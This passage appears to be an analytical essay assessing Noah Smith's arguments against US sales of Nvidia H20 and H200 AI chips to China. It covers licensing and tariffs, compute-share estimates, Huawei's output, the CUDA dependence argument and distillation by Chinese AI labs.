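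The precedent could matter more than the money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reported disbelief among experts in security, economics and law. If the government earns money each time it approves a sale, it has a reason to approve more. It may also have a harder time persuading the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking equipment for the sake of security.

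### Smith's mistaken account in January 2026

In January 2026, less than six months after his angry July post, Smith gave a very different account of the H20 decision in Noahpinion. He wrote that there had been "a rumor" in mid-2025 that Trump would allow the sales, and that the administration had "backed off amid a torrent of criticism from hawkish elites".

Phenomenal World (2025) reported that security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, calling the reversal "a strategic misstep". But the administration stuck to its decision. Nvidia had announced it in July, Trump defended it in August, and Commerce issued licences. After that, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. Smith's July post also treated the decision as a fact and quoted a Bloomberg report about it at length.

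Smith had already been a little careless about the H20 in July, when he wrote that Trump had "considered" curbing sales. According to the Bloomberg report he quoted in the same post, Trump's team had barred Nvidia in April from selling the chip without a permit.

The January mistake makes the critics in Washington look more powerful than they were, since they failed to stop the H20 licences. It also left out evidence that would have supported Smith's argument in that post that China would never let itself become dependent on American chips. Only months earlier, Beijing had told its companies not to buy the H20, even though Washington was willing to allow the sales.

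## Why does Smith oppose selling China more powerful chips?

Smith thinks selling China the H200 would give Chinese AI companies much more compute without slowing China's efforts to make its own chips. He argued this in January 2026 in Noahpinion, a few weeks after Trump said he would allow the sales. Trump was still refusing to sell China the newer Blackwell chips, but the H200 was better than anything China could make. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, then China's best AI chip.

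### Few H200s reached mainland China

Under Trump's arrangement, the US government collects 25% of the chips' value as an import tariff, which would be $250 million on $1 billion of chips. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States and pays the tariff before sending them to China. The tariff looks less like an unconstitutional export tax than the 15% revenue share on the H20 did, but the objection to charging for a security licence still applies.

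In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 export applications case by case. It later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But deliveries were still negligible in July, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

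Beijing was now the main obstacle, issuing its own import licences case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval.

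Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If they cost about $25,000 each, that would be roughly 96,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said without explaining why that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to start again.

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect the same week, on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

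### How much would unlimited sales have helped China?

Smith quoted an estimate by Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress of how chip exports would affect the US lead over China in AI compute. With no AI chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales to China, it would gain only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

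The table sets US compute at 100 in each case.

| Case | US lead | China's compute (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling, FP8 | 21 times | 4.8 |
| No exports or smuggling, FP4 | 49 times | 2.0 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, FP8 | 4.0 to 1.3 times | 25 to 77 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, FP4 | 6.7 to 2.1 times | 15 to 48 |

The institute's summary gives the smallest lead as 1.2 times, which would put China at 83, but its detailed results give 1.3. The detailed results also seem to mislabel the range of 4.0 to 1.3 as the FP4 case. By the institute's reasoning, that range must be the FP8 case, because FP4 helps the United States more.

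Blackwell chips can calculate in FP4, a four-bit number format, but Hopper and Huawei chips can't. The B300, the top Blackwell chip, is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Khan and colleagues assume that about 70% of new US compute could benefit. Tripling that 70% makes the total 2.4 times as large, which accounts for the difference between 21 and 49. When they wrote in December 2025, AI companies weren't yet getting this extra speed in training, so the FP8 figures were closer to actual practice.

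The range in each sales case depends largely on Chinese demand. Khan and colleagues assume China would spend as much on H200s as it would have on Blackwells, helped by up to $15 billion in government subsidies. The institute expected China to buy more than 2 million chips in a year if there were no limits, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

That money would buy only about 70% as much training compute as it would with Blackwells. Matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, which together cost about 23% more and need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and about 1.5 times as much electricity. Servers account for 71% of the cost of a typical training cluster, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. An equivalent H200 cluster therefore costs about 45% more than a Blackwell one, close to the 50% premium that the institute gives.

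The comparison Smith quoted exaggerates the effect of the sales, because the cases with H200 sales also assume that China smuggles in some Blackwells. These are the only chips China has in the model that gain from FP4, so the difference between the table's FP8 and FP4 results gives a rough estimate of their share, a little over a fifth of China's compute. In the FP8 case where China reaches 25, about 5 would come from its own chips, 5 from smuggling and 15 from H200s, so the H200s would still account for most of the increase.

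The estimate also leaves out chips that China already had. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about three times China's 4.6 million. These figures count weak and powerful chips equally, so the gap in compute was larger, though probably still far less than 21 times.

Actual sales were far below the institute's scenario. Ten companies buying up to 100,000 chips each could have bought at most a million, about half the expected demand. The roughly 96,000 chips in Nvidia's October quarter would be about 5% of that demand. Carnegie thought the key question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand of these chips or several million. So far, the number in mainland China seems to be well below even the lower figure.

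Smith also took the H200 decision as proof that Trump "does not care about staying ahead of China in the AI race". That goes too far, since Trump had just refused to allow Blackwell sales to China and had kept the controls on chipmaking equipment. In July 2025, Smith had looked at a similarly mixed record and decided that Trump hadn't switched sides.

### Would American chips keep China dependent?

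Supporters of the sales say they would help the United States in the long run by keeping China reliant on American chips and slowing its own chip industry. This dependence argument rests largely on CUDA, the software platform that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Just Security sees some merit in the argument, because companies that write their code and train their engineers for CUDA find it costly to switch. If Chinese companies stay with Nvidia, Huawei gets less revenue to spend on new chips and fewer skilled users to help fix its software.

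Smith replies that Chinese companies will buy every Chinese chip they can get, and American chips as well. He had already mocked the dependence argument in November 2025, probably in *At least five interesting things*, one of his regular roundups. If Americans announce that they are selling chips to keep China hooked, he wrote, its leaders, "being smarter than, say, a gerbil," will not fall for it.

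In January he also quoted the cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch, who expected China to train models on Nvidia's chips while it kept investing in Huawei's, then drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei's were good enough. Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, was also sceptical, telling NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025) that Beijing was "dead set" on building its own chip industry.

The disagreement depends on whether Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes. If it can, selling China an H200 adds to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Otherwise, the H200 may replace a Huawei chip, as supporters of the dependence argument claim. In 2026 the evidence mostly supported Smith's view. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips that year, far more than public estimates suggested, it would produce only about 4% as much computing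 power as Nvidia.

The software part of the argument is harder to dismiss. Huawei's software is unreliable, and the best people to improve it are the engineers at leading AI companies such as DeepSeek, who would rather use Nvidia's chips. A complete ban might push them to work with Huawei. Khan and colleagues accept that this is plausible but think it's already happening. They say the Chinese government made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips even though the company owned Nvidia chips, and that this caused a training run to fail. They add that better software won't help Huawei much while it can't make enough chips.

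Smith was right that China's leaders wouldn't let the country become dependent on Nvidia. But he also expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of American chips, and in 2026 Beijing kept most of those chips out of the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, says Beijing did this to create demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

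If that's the reason, Beijing must think H200s would take sales from Chinese chipmakers. So the dependence argument may be right about how the market works, but it fails because the Chinese government can overrule the market.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, gives a different reason for letting China depend on foreign chips. Like Labenz, he argues that China would then have more to lose from a war over Taiwan. This argument doesn't depend on Nvidia holding Huawei back, so Smith's point about buying both kinds of chip doesn't answer it. But it works only if China relies on Taiwan's chips heavily enough to fear losing them, and Beijing is trying to prevent that.

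### Beijing's complaints and the "Galapagos syndrome"

Smith also pointed out that China is always calling for the United States to end its export controls. If the controls helped China build its own chip industry, he wrote, China would welcome them, or at least not complain much.

This isn't strong evidence. The controls could hurt Chinese AI companies now and still help Chinese chipmakers later, and Beijing would have reason to complain about the immediate harm. Beijing also loses nothing by complaining, and may win concessions in trade talks. And since it objects to the controls on equipment as well, its complaints don't show how much it minds being denied Nvidia's chips.

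Beijing's actions are better evidence of its priorities than its complaints are. When the United States offered H200s to ten Chinese companies, Beijing rejected most of the chips, which suggests that it cared more about protecting its own chipmakers than about getting the extra compute quickly. But it let some in, and Chinese companies could use others abroad, so it evidently still saw some value in them.

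Smith also thought the controls could hold China's chip industry back by limiting its sales abroad. Japanese mobile phones were once so specialized for their home market that they sold poorly elsewhere, a problem known as "Galapagos syndrome" after the islands where species evolved in isolation. Smith suggested that the same could happen to Chinese chips if Chinese AI companies bought only from Chinese suppliers. The industry would then stay smaller, which would preserve an advantage for American and allied chipmakers.

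This is possible, but Huawei can't currently make enough AI chips for China, so a lack of foreign customers would limit it only once it had chips to spare. By then it may have customers abroad. A reader commenting on Smith's post said that Huawei had trained 50,000 engineers in Malaysia and 27,000 in Egypt, and suggested that it was building a separate market outside Nvidia's reach.

American policy could help Huawei do that. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies that qualify. Technopolis News suggests the restrictions could push overseas data centres towards Nvidia's rivals.

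### If older chips are enough, why buy Nvidia's?

In April 2026 Huang defended chip sales in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Patel replied that the United States needed to stay ahead in dangerous capabilities such as hacking, where Anthropic's new Mythos model was reportedly very strong. Huang answered that Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, and that China could match it by linking more of its older chips.

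Smith found this incoherent. Nvidia was making up to $120 billion a year in profit, mostly from AI chips, and he asked why customers would pay so much if cheap Chinese chips could do the job, and why China would need Nvidia if it already had enough compute. Huang had also undercut himself by saying that Chinese researchers devised clever algorithms because they were "limited in compute". Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, also complained that Huang was trying "to have many things both ways".

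Smith asks a good question about price, but it doesn't refute Huang. Customers may pay more for Nvidia's chips to save time, electricity and engineering work, even if a buyer with enough money could train the same model on older chips. The Chinese government might accept the extra time and expense for a model it considered vital to national security.

Huawei's limited output is a bigger problem for Huang's argument. According to AI Frontiers, about 132 of Huawei's 910C chips have the processing power of 100 H200s, before any losses from linking them together. Buyers could accept that ratio if there were enough chips, but Huawei can't make nearly enough to match American supply. Huang said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, but most factories that make ordinary chips can't make advanced AI processors.

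Huang's argument is stronger for a single project. CSIS thinks the total number of chips in each country matters less than whether China can bring enough of them together. With 4.6 million AI chips of varying quality, China could plausibly train one model like Mythos while having far too few chips to serve customers and run experiments on the scale of American companies.

The April post also helps explain why chip sales matter more to Smith now than in 2022, when he considered the equipment controls more important. He thinks chip sales are being debated only because of the "stunning success" of the equipment controls. A ban on Nvidia's chips would do little if China could make plenty of good AI chips itself, but it can't, so foreign chips are its quickest way to get more compute. Smith has also come to see AI models as part of deterrence, which gives him a new reason to care who has the compute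 to train them.

ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* still argues that the debate over chip sales may distract from controls on chipmaking equipment. It criticizes the Trump administration for doing almost nothing to close the remaining loopholes in those controls, although China's chipmakers couldn't produce even their current small output without foreign tools.

### How much of America's lead comes from compute?

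Chinese companies train their models overwhelmingly on American chips, according to Khan and colleagues, and some leading Chinese AI companies have said publicly that a shortage of compute is holding them back. This makes it hard to accept that China doesn't need Nvidia, as Rakesh Kumar claimed in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025). Kumar, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Illinois, is one of several critics who think the export controls do more harm than good. He argued that they only pushed China to build its own AI hardware. They probably did speed up that effort, though Xi had started it well before 2022.

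Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* weighs the value of an AI lead against the damage to American companies' position in world markets. Its case for looser controls depends on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) not being imminent. Nobody knows whether it is imminent, but AI is doing more of the work of AI research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but Khan and colleagues argue that the more AI speeds up AI research, the more a lead in compute could matter. That would make selling chips to China more harmful even if superintelligence is a long way off.

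How much American companies lose also depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. H200s and Blackwells use much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity, so when these are scarce, making more chips for China can leave fewer for everyone else. When Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments, Kress said demand for newer chips would protect its overall revenue. But Nvidia could still lose Chinese customers for good.

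Smith wrote in January that limited compute was the main reason Chinese models were worse than American ones. But the gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in new chips. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and only months behind the top American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

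One reason is that Chinese companies have more compute than China's own factories provide. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. It quotes an export lawyer who says the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, Chinese companies' success is weak evidence of how well they would do without American chips.

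Another reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation can save a lot of compute because the company that copies a model doesn't have to repeat all the experiments behind it. Carnegie notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training and running its public models.

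Chip controls can make it harder for a Chinese company to do original research or to run a finished model for millions of users, though they can't stop it from copying what an American model has already learned. If AI matters in war in the ways Smith suggests, such as large-scale hacking or drone swarms, China would need enough chips to run many copies of its best model at once, even if that model were only a few months behind.
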